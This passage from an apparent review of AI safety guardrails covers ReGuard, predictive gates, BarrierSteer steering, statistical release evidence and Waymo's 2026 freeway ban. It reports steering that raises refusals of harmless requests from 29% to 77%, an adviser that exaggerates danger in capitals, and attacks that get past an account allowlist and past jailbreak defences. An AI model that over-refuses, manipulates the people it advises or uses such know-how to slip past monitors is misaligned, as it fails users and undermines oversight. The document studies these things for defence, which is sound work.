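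The fix doesn't help if the attacker's account is in the real transaction history. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get it there by sending the victim an unrequested payment. A rule that accepts only accounts the user has previously paid would block this attack.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every recorded event:

- **The action:** time, actor, tool, type of action, object and recipient.
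- **Its authority:** source of the information, approval, session and level of trust.
- **Its effect:** the state before and after.

To test the daily payment limit, a benchmark must record the amount and time of each payment. None of the three audited benchmarks, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, records real times, so they can't be used to tell whether two payments fell on the same day.

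## Guardrails that predict consequences and choose a safe alternative

A gate that blocks an action still leaves the agent to decide what to do next. Pandya and colleagues argue that an agent's harm comes from a sequence of actions and their effects on the world, so a guardrail has to judge each action by its consequences. It must also offer a safe alternative, because refusing is itself an action and can be the wrong one. Their guardrail, ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), predicts whether failure can still be avoided after an action, and replaces the action if it can't.

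### When stopping is safe

Whether a refusal is safe depends on what happens while the agent does nothing. A gate can hold an e-mail until a person reviews it, and the only harm is delay. But a car moving at 10 metres per second travels another five metres in half a second even if the agent gives no answer.

Many office tasks fall between these two. If an agent stops after switching off an old server but before starting the new one, customers have no service until it resumes. Engineers can sometimes make stopping safe by reordering the steps, here by starting the new server first.

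*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) assumes that stopping is always safe. Its agents have an action called HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. HALT is the only fallback controller the system needs, and the remaining danger is a call that nobody can undo, such as one that deletes a database. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that handles e-mail, but not for one that drives a car.

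### A shopping budget worked by hand

ReGuard starts from a number that Pandya and colleagues call the failure margin, the distance between the present state and failure. (It is not an allowance for errors in a model, which is what "margin" has meant so far.) For a car it is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent it is

ℓ = budget − cart total

The safety value is the best achievable worst margin:

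V(z) = max over controllers of [ min over t of ℓ(sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and z is the agent's record of what it has observed and done. V measures how close the best possible run comes to failure, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but with a text history in place of position and speed. If V is negative, no sequence of actions can avoid failure.

Suppose the budget is $50 and the cart holds five items, at $35, $30, $25, $15 and $10. The agent can remove three of them before checkout. The margin counts only at checkout, because an over-budget cart does no harm before then. Removing the three most expensive items would leave a total of $25, which is $25 under budget, so the value at the start is +25. But this agent prefers to remove the cheapest item first.

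| Step | Cart | Agent's proposal | Lowest total it could still reach | Value | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35, $30, $25, $15, $10 | Remove the $10 item | $40 | +10 | Allow |
| 2 | $35, $30, $25, $15 | Remove the $15 item | $55 | −5 | Remove the $35 item instead |
| 3 | $30, $25, $15 | Remove the $15 item | $55 | −5 | Remove the $30 item instead |

The agent checks out at $40. Without the guardrail, it would have reached checkout with $65 in the cart. The guardrail did not block the first mistake because there was still time to recover, although that mistake cut the best possible margin from $25 to $10.

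A guardrail that predicted only one step ahead could not have done this. At step 2, every removal leaves between $70 and $90 in the cart, so all the options appear to be over budget. Refusing would not have helped either if checkout went ahead anyway.

In a real shop, though, the agent can usually abandon the cart without paying. A few lines of code could also solve this task, because removing the most expensive item first is always the best choice. The example shows how a safety value works, but it is a weak argument for training a network to estimate one.

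### Training a language model to estimate the value

The values in the table come from working backwards from checkout. The general rule is a Bellman equation, which defines the value now in terms of the value one step later:

V(z) = max over a of min{ ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)] }

where a is the action, s′ is the next state, z′ is the next record and E is an average over what might happen.

Using the average is a weakness when outcomes are uncertain. If an action leads to a value of +20 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise, the average is +13, so the action counts as safe under the equation. Pandya and colleagues mention an established worst-case version for situations the agent can't tell apart, but they don't use it.

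Nobody can list every web page an agent might read, so a network has to learn the values by reinforcement learning. Standard algorithms need an equation that converges when they apply it repeatedly, and discounting provides one:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Q is the value of taking action a, and γ was 0.99 in training. The first term gives credit for the margin at the next step, so too low a γ can mask a later failure. Suppose a car's margins over the next three steps will be 20, 10 and −1 metres whatever it does. The true value is −1. The discounted value is −0.7 with γ = 0.99, but +2.1 with γ = 0.9, which would wrongly rate the car as safe.

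Pandya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, so that the scores it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) become Q values. The same network therefore serves as both the monitor and the fallback controller.

Optimising for safety alone can make a language model write gibberish. To avoid this, ReGuard chooses only among the tokens that make up 90% of the original model's probability. The usual remedy, a penalty for departing from the original model, would have shifted the zero threshold between safe and unsafe. Training on one graphics card took 66 hours for driving and 150 for shopping.

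ReGuard allows an action if its Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights, and one trained copy protected agents of three different sizes. But each copy handles only one fixed limit. Cutting the budget to $40 lowers every value in the hand calculation by 10, but ReGuard might need retraining for the new limit.

### Results in driving and shopping

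In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres per second. Every half-second, the controller reads a text description of the car's surroundings and either steers left, steers right or goes straight. The car has no brakes, so refusing to act is never safe. Pandya and colleagues chose driving, which they describe as a standard toy problem, because they could compare ReGuard with a nearly ideal filter computed from the true state. For this test, they extended the equation to include reaching the goal.

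The table shows how each guardrail did when it chose every action itself.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, rewarded by a language model's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the filter that had the true state, although it had only text. Its monitor was much weaker. The monitor classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's recovery would fail, so it overestimated ReGuard's ability to recover. Discounting pushes values in that direction, but Pandya and colleagues didn't test whether it caused the overestimate. GPT-5 correctly classified 92% of the unsafe actions, but only because it rated nearly every action as unsafe, including 98%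 of the safe ones.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a guard in the style of Llama Guard to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. Its only response was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, but no more cars reached the goal than without the guard. Adding a good fallback controller barely helped, since the guard often raised the alarm too late for recovery. A monitor therefore has to raise the alarm while its particular fallback can still succeed.

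In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model, only when it predicted danger. It gave advice on 62% of steps, and the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that ignored advice unless it sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice, so these results measure how well it persuaded the drivers, not how well it predicted consequences. For the second driver, it stressed the danger and put its instruction in capitals. A reward based only on crashes doesn't discourage exaggerated warnings, so a product would need a separate limit on what the adviser may say.

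The shopping test set a $50 budget, allowed up to five removals and used only eight starting carts. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight, and the small model that ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. A difference of two carts could easily be due to chance.

The general models in these comparisons are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and ran with minimal reasoning. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would work as a filter. The comparison with the guard that could only stop is less dated, because that guard failed due to its timing and its lack of an alternative, and a newer model would not fix those problems by itself.

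### Consequences predicted in words

An agent's designer can also ask a language model to predict what an action would lead to. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The upgrade looks harmless, but it breaks system services that depend on the old version, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system.

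The guardrail predicts an action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task, and lists any written rules that the outcome would break. If every proposed action is too risky, it sends the agent an explanation of the problem and prompts it for another action and a revised plan. The reported safety score is above 97.6% on both benchmarks. *DreamGuard* (2026) points out that predicting consequences for every action can take a lot of computation.

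In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the design on newer models in November. Each model acted as the agent and predicted the consequences of its actions. The table compares runs without predictions to runs where a gate blocked actions with bad predicted outcomes. The office scores range from 0 to 100.

| Model | Keeping to the rules, office tasks | Completing office tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
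|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate helped all four models follow the rules in office tasks, but in simulated household tasks only Gemini improved. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. When the agents could choose whether to ask for a prediction, they usually changed their action after getting one, but seldom from an unsafe action to a safe one.

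Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions for Qwen's office tasks. When they kept the gate's decisions but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text, the rule-keeping score rose by another 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. Blocking therefore produced the safety gain, while the explanations helped the agent finish its work. When they reversed the predictions, so that the gate blocked what it should have allowed, completion fell to 13.7 and the rule-keeping score reached 90.1, because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules.

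Zhao and colleagues also tested the gate with perfect knowledge of the next step, by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and giving the gate the real result. The rule-keeping score was 84.7, no better than with predictions, because agents still broke rules later in the task. This supports Pandya and colleagues' view that safety depends on the whole sequence of actions. But looking further ahead is harder, and several models missed more of the risky actions beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy sometimes held steady anyway, because most actions are harmless.

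### When the predicted world is wrong

ReGuard was trained in simulators whose rules also held in its tests. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) changed the rules after training by adding a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. The car had learned its safety values from runs imagined by a world model. Those values stayed too high after the change, and the cars with existing filters hit an obstacle.

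Two of those filters, ACoFi and UNISafe, were designed to handle such errors. ACoFi, the adaptive filter that Huriot and colleagues tested on a simulated car, compares each predicted safety value with a later estimate. The same wrong model produced both values, so they agreed, and the measured error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. UNISafe checks for disagreement among several learned predictors, but they all expected the same wrong speed.

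Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's prediction with what the camera shows one step later. They use recent errors to set an adaptive conformal margin, which is a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius. In the slippery zone, the radius grew immediately and the car steered away in time.

They also replayed recorded runs on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters.

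A gate for a language-model agent could make a similar check by predicting each tool's reply and becoming more cautious when a reply differs from the prediction. But the gate would react only after its first wrong prediction, which is too late if that prediction concerned an irreversible payment.

### Can people check a safety value?

The failure margin is easy to read because its formula, "budget minus cart total", makes clear that the hazard is overspending, and anyone can check the result from a receipt. The learned value comes from a network with a billion parameters, and no reviewer can follow the computation that produced −5.

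The value is in dollars, which is an advantage over an abstract risk score. A value of +10 means the best sequence of removals is predicted to end about $10 under budget. Engineers can record the value whenever the fallback controller takes over, let the fallback finish, and compare the prediction with the actual margin. These records would reveal ReGuard's overconfidence about recovery, but not its cause.

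Baheri and Wei calculate a risk from facts that people can read. Engineers choose a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as "holds write permission" and "inside a protected directory". Each combination of answers is a state, and logs of past runs show how often each type of call leads from one state to another. The risk of irreversible harm within k steps is then

R_k(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·R_{k−1}(s′)

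where R is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after HALT. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous permitted call, so the result holds for any language model. A program removes permissions until the risk is low enough. The outcome is a list of allowed calls for each state, which a reviewer can read line by line.

Logs are finite, so the method adds an allowance for error to the probability of harm estimated from them. Suppose there are 20 combinations of state and call, each with two possible outcomes, and engineers want 95% confidence. Baheri and Wei's formula then gives an allowance of 5.8 percentage points for a call with 1,000 recorded uses. Reducing the allowance to 0.6 points takes 100,000 uses. The method therefore suits calls that agents make very often.

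In their tests, seven agents, six of them built on open language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. The guarantee fails if the facts leave out something that matters, such as which folder a delete command applies to, or if a call can have a result the engineers didn't list.

### Steering a reply while the model writes it

A language model's reply is also a sequence of actions, one token at a time. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) assigns the unfinished text a safety value, the average safety score of the finished replies the model would produce from that point. The filter allows only tokens that keep this value above a threshold c.

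Suppose the score is the chance that the finished reply is harmless, and c is 0.5. If one possible next word leads to a harmless reply 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, the filter removes the second. The paper proves that the filtered model's own value never falls below c. The proof assumes the values are correct, so errors in estimating them can let the filtered model's value fall below c.

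Other methods change the model's hidden states instead of its choice of words. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text, and it affects the words that follow. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a classifier b on these hidden states to be positive for safe text and negative for harmful text. They then use b as a control barrier function, like the spare distance of the braking car.

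If the latest hidden state hₜ falls on the harmful side, their method, BarrierSteer, finds the smallest change to the model's step that satisfies

∇b(hₜ)·u + α·b(hₜ) ≥ 0

Here u is the corrected step from the previous hidden state, ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, b(h) = h, and the model moves it from 1 to −0.5. With α = 0.01, the corrected step must be at least +0.005, so the new state is 1.005. The calculation takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token.

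Tran and colleagues tested four small models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows how often attacks produced harmful text, without and with BarrierSteer, and the models' scores on a school mathematics test. The adaptive attack adjusts itself to the defended model.

| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 74% → 74% |
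| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 25% → 13% |

The results against standard attacks are strong, but the classifier's training data came from the same nine attack methods, applied to other harmful requests. The adaptive attack better indicates how the method would perform against a determined attacker, and it still succeeded in about half of the attempts on Gemma. Qwen's mathematics score fell by half, although Tran and colleagues conclude that the method preserves the models' usefulness. Three other steering methods caused a similar drop in Qwen, so the problem may not be specific to BarrierSteer.

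Stronger steering makes the safe alternative more like a refusal. Raising the steering parameter α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. But it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 29% to 77% and lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 56% to 38%.

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition for the learned b, assuming that the hidden state moves in a nearly straight line over one token. They don't prove that a positive b means harmless text. The classifier learned that link from crudely labeled examples, in which every token of a harmful reply counted as harmful, even a polite opening.

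An ordinary barrier also allows the state to run right along the boundary, where a small error in the classifier matters most. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a barrier-Lyapunov function to keep a minimum distance. If h is how far a toxicity score lies below its limit, and ε is the smallest distance allowed, the function is

V(h) = log( h/(h − ε) )

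With ε = 0.1, V is 0.4 at h = 0.3, rises to 1.1 at h = 0.15, and grows without limit as h approaches 0.1. The filter keeps V from growing too large, so h can't reach 0.1.

The proof covers an idealised transformer (the type of network behind language models) that changes continuously instead of layer by layer. It also requires a smooth classifier, a suitable starting state, unlimited power to change the first token, and a region where such changes affect the score.

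The only test used two tokens. The new filter's closest approach to the limit was typically 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier, but its corrections were 56 times as large. In 1.3% of runs, h still fell below 0.1, probably because the computer updated the correction in steps while the proof assumes continuous updates. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed models. Even with a perfect proof, the filter would not stop a threat that the classifier scored as harmless.

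## Deciding whether the bounded system may be released

A release decision covers the controller, its filter, its fallback controller and the conditions in which people may use them. Whoever makes the decision, such as a regulator or a hospital's safety officer, needs evidence about all of these together. In their survey of safety in robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that making one layer safer doesn't by itself make the complete system safe.

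### What to ask for

| Evidence | What it should contain | A common shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and their assumptions | The hazard, value, assumed dynamics and action for every limit | A following distance without the words "dry roads only" |
| Tests of controller, filter and fallback together | Runs that force the filter to act, some of them on the real machine | A separate report for each part |
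| Results outside the training range | Success, and the closest approach to each limit, as each change grows | One average score |
| Cost of interventions | How often the filter acts, how often it had no need to, and how much work the system still completes | Only a count of prevented failures |
| A plan for conditions nobody listed | Who or what notices them, what the system does next, and who can restrict its use | "The operator will monitor the system" |

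Testing the parts separately can miss faults in how they interact. For example, suppose a controller estimates b, the strength of its steering, from how far the car moves after each correction. The car is one metre from the middle of its lane, and the true b is 1. The controller proposes a full correction, but the filter halves it, so the car moves half a metre. If the controller calculates b from the correction it proposed instead of the halved one, it gets 0.5 and doubles its gain. Its next correction moves the car a whole metre, to half a metre past the middle. The controller would pass a test without the filter, and the filter worked as intended.

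Kim and colleagues also separate formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical results. An assessor can label each claim in an application as one of these three. A proof needs a list of assumptions, and a statistical bound needs a description of the conditions the testers sampled. A benchmark score comes with neither, and it may measure capability rather than safety.

### What 300 successful runs prove

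Suppose a system fails in a share p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough successful runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

For p = 1%, that takes 299 runs, usually rounded to 300. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs 473.

The result applies only to the conditions in the test. If 270 of the 300 runs were on dry roads and 30 on wet ones, the failure rate on wet roads could still be as high as 9.5%. The runs must also be independent. Three hundred laps of one car park on one afternoon share the same surface, light and temperature, so they provide much less evidence than 300 runs in different places.

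Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A controller that fails in exactly 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing. If a company submits ten such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one.

The same arithmetic applies to mileage requirements. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a company to test a car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to offer a commercial service. A car with no crashes in 50,000 miles could still have a true rate of 60 crashes per million miles. According to a study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), human drivers have about 4.06 crashes per million miles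 that are serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Showing that a car does no worse would take about 740,000 crash-free miles. The required mileage is therefore a minimum, and most of the justification for release has to come from the safety case, a structured argument that the rules also require.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that a neural network meets this standard would take three billion hours without such a failure. That much testing is infeasible, since 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years.

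A simple filter offers a way around this. Suppose the controller needs rescuing no more than once in 100 hours, which a few hundred hours of testing can establish. If the filter fails in only one rescue in ten million, the combined rate is

1/100 × 1/10,000,000 = one in a billion per hour

Trials can't establish the filter's failure rate either, but if the filter is as short as the one for the braking car, engineers can instead prove its logic correct, inspect every line, and use failure records for its sensors and brakes.

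The multiplication is valid only if whatever makes the controller need rescuing doesn't also make the filter fail. Mud on a shared camera violates this condition, as does a false assumption about the dynamics. If the car spends 5% of its hours on roads too slippery for the filter's braking model, and every rescue there fails, the rate is 0.05 × 1/100, or one failure in 2,000 hours. An assessor therefore learns more from checking the braking assumption than from another proof of the filter's logic.

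### Verifying an operating region by sampling

Simulated runs take little enough computing to repeat thousands of times. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses them to produce a controller and a stated region of starting states in which it has passed a sampling test.

The method begins with a small region mathematically certified for a simple linear controller. A neural network trains on scenarios from this region, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The software then samples new scenarios at random. If a run breaks a limit or earns too little reward, its scenario joins the training set, the network trains again, and the sampling restarts. When no sampled run fails, the software stretches the region in one direction and repeats the process. If it can't verify the larger region, it returns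 to the last one that passed and tries another direction.

The final claim is that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios in the region lead to a failure, which the formula shows requires 459 successful runs. But the 1% chance of error applies to each verification, so a search that verifies many candidates is more likely to pass a bad one.

Curcio and colleagues tested the method on a cart-pole, which has four state variables, and a quadrotor, which has twelve. The verified region had 6.14 times the volume of the certified one for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. Both figures correspond to stretching the region by about 57% in each direction on average, and the quadrotor's is larger because volume grows quickly with the number of variables.

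Four controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning methods failed the same verification, even in the small regions. Their average returns had levelled off in training, so the training curves did not show the problem. One was trained with an explicit penalty for breaking limits but still broke a limit in 2.6% of cart-pole scenarios and 48% of quadrotor scenarios.

The verified controllers also worked on real machines. In six cart-pole tests, three with a powerful fan blowing, the verified controller trained with noise settled within two seconds. The certified linear controller took more than 18 seconds in five of the six. On the quadrotor, the linear controller failed when the fan was on, while the verified ones completed the course.

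The certificate covers only the simulated scenarios. Both quadrotor controllers from the first stage of training passed verification in the small region, then failed in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a controller is ready for use. That is plausible, but the later controllers also trained for longer, so we can't separate the effect of the larger region from that of the extra training. The disturbances were noise in the observations and actions, so a certificate meant to cover a heavier payload would need scenarios that include one.

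### Judging a new controller from the old one's records

Engineers often want to replace a safe controller already in use with a better one trained in a simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) offers a test for this case, called Dejavu. It uses records from the old controller to evaluate the new one, so the new one never acts on the real system before it passes. If the simulator is poor, the test needs more data, but its guarantee is no weaker.

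The method reweights the records. Suppose a delivery robot's old controller takes a shortcut on 20% of trips, and the candidate would take it on 30%. The records contain 1,000 trips.

| Route | Recorded trips | Trips that broke a limit | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 200 | 20 | 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Long way | 800 | 8 | 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 | 7 |

The old controller broke a limit on 2.8% of trips, and the estimate for the candidate is 3.7%. When a run contains many decisions, the software multiplies the weights of all the decisions so far.

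An estimate can be low by luck, so Dejavu also calculates an upper confidence bound, using a method based on betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on each run that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. Low-cost runs increase the gambler's money and high-cost runs reduce it. If the true average were at or above the limit, the chance of ever reaching $20 would be at most 5%. The test can therefore stop as soon as the gambler reaches $20, and nobody has to fix the number of runs in advance.

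Dejavu also deals with the company that submits ten controllers. Engineers set a limit on the probability of ever releasing an unsafe controller and divide it among all future tests. In the simplest schedule, the first test gets half of the limit, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never total more than the limit. Dejavu wastes less of it by reusing the share of each passed test for later ones.

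Tangri and Calliess tried Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with a second, altered simulator in place of the real world. For one robot, the motors were 10 to 30% stronger than in training. With a total risk of 10%, including the risk that the first controller was unsafe, Dejavu stayed within its target on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older test of the same kind was also safe but hardly ever approved an improvement. A method that trained directly in the altered simulator earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit.

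Several assumptions restrict its use:

- "Safe" means that the average cost is below a limit, so a candidate can pass and still fail everyone in a small group, as the dosing controller did.
- The old controller must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. An insulin pump that always gives the same dose in the same state provides no evidence about any other dose.
- The real dynamics must stay fixed. Records from the summer don't certify a car for the winter, and Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics for future work.
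- The software caps very large weights, and the proof assumes that the cap never takes effect. If it does, the estimated cost is too low. Uncapped weights average 1, but on the three tasks the capped ones averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98. The good results are therefore experimental evidence, without the full force of the theorem.

The test also needs a lot of data. On the task with the stronger motors, it used about 9.6 million steps. For an insulin pump that acts every five minutes, that would be 91 years of treatment. A manufacturer with thousands of patients could collect that much data, but a single clinic could not.

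### What to watch after release

Accidents are too rare to give early warning, so operators need quantities that change sooner.

| Quantity | What a change may mean | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per kilometre | More: new conditions or a worse controller. None at all: a broken filter | 30 in 10,000 km, when tests predicted 20 |
| Prediction error | The model behind the limits no longer fits | Three of ten hard stops exceed a margin meant to fail for 5% |
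| Near misses | The margin is being used up | Any stop with less than a metre to spare |

Chance alone would set off the first trigger about 2% of the time and the second about 1%. An operator who checks both every day on fresh data will get about one false alarm a month. Stricter triggers would give fewer false alarms but react later.

People need to agree on a response to each trigger before release, when nobody is yet losing money from a pause. The response to the second trigger could be to apply the wet-road limits at once and investigate afterwards. The plan should also state what evidence would justify restoring the original conditions.

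A count of events means little without the distance or time over which they happened. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that most US companies with driverless cars don't publish their mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. They also let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive, or how many it may run, without withdrawing its permit.

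The rules provide for conditions that nobody listed. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. This helps even when a car's software can't recognise the emergency, as long as an official knows about it.

### Waymo's record and its freeway ban

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025.

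Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities. The reduction varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco.

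On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The trouble had begun in April, and Waymo gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
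| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software in 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | With updated software, cars begin to return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on Route 101 |
| 11 November | California bars driverless freeway operation |

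Waymo had resumed public freeway rides only on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the dates of the Route 101 entries. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department's spokesperson cites "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working and a car that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its correction works. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

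The crash record is compatible with the ban because an injury count leaves out a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone, however close it came to the workers. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025, so the record through June comes largely from other driving. California's order restricts the one condition in which the failures recurred and leaves the rest of the service running.

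Trials of ordinary size could easily have missed the problem. Waymo said in May that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). Seven entries in a day would then be a failure rate of at most 0.07%, and a system with that rate would pass a 300-run test about four times in five. The rate at freeway closures was probably higher, if most of the 10,000 were simple roadworks on city streets. The seven entries were also not independent, because the cars ran the same software and one weakness can affect a whole fleet on the same day.

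Waymo said that in May its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a conflict between limits. The update changed the priorities, improved recognition and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The November entries are strong evidence that the update was not enough, though they don't show which part fell short.

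Three hundred varied closures without an entry would be a weak argument for a second return. They would put the failure rate below 1% per closure, but a fleet that met 100 closures a day could still enter one daily. A simpler limit would keep cars off any stretch of freeway with a scheduled closure, which code can check against a list. Waymo's June changes already included better identification of planned construction zones. Police traffic breaks aren't on any list, however, so the car would still have to recognise them on the road.
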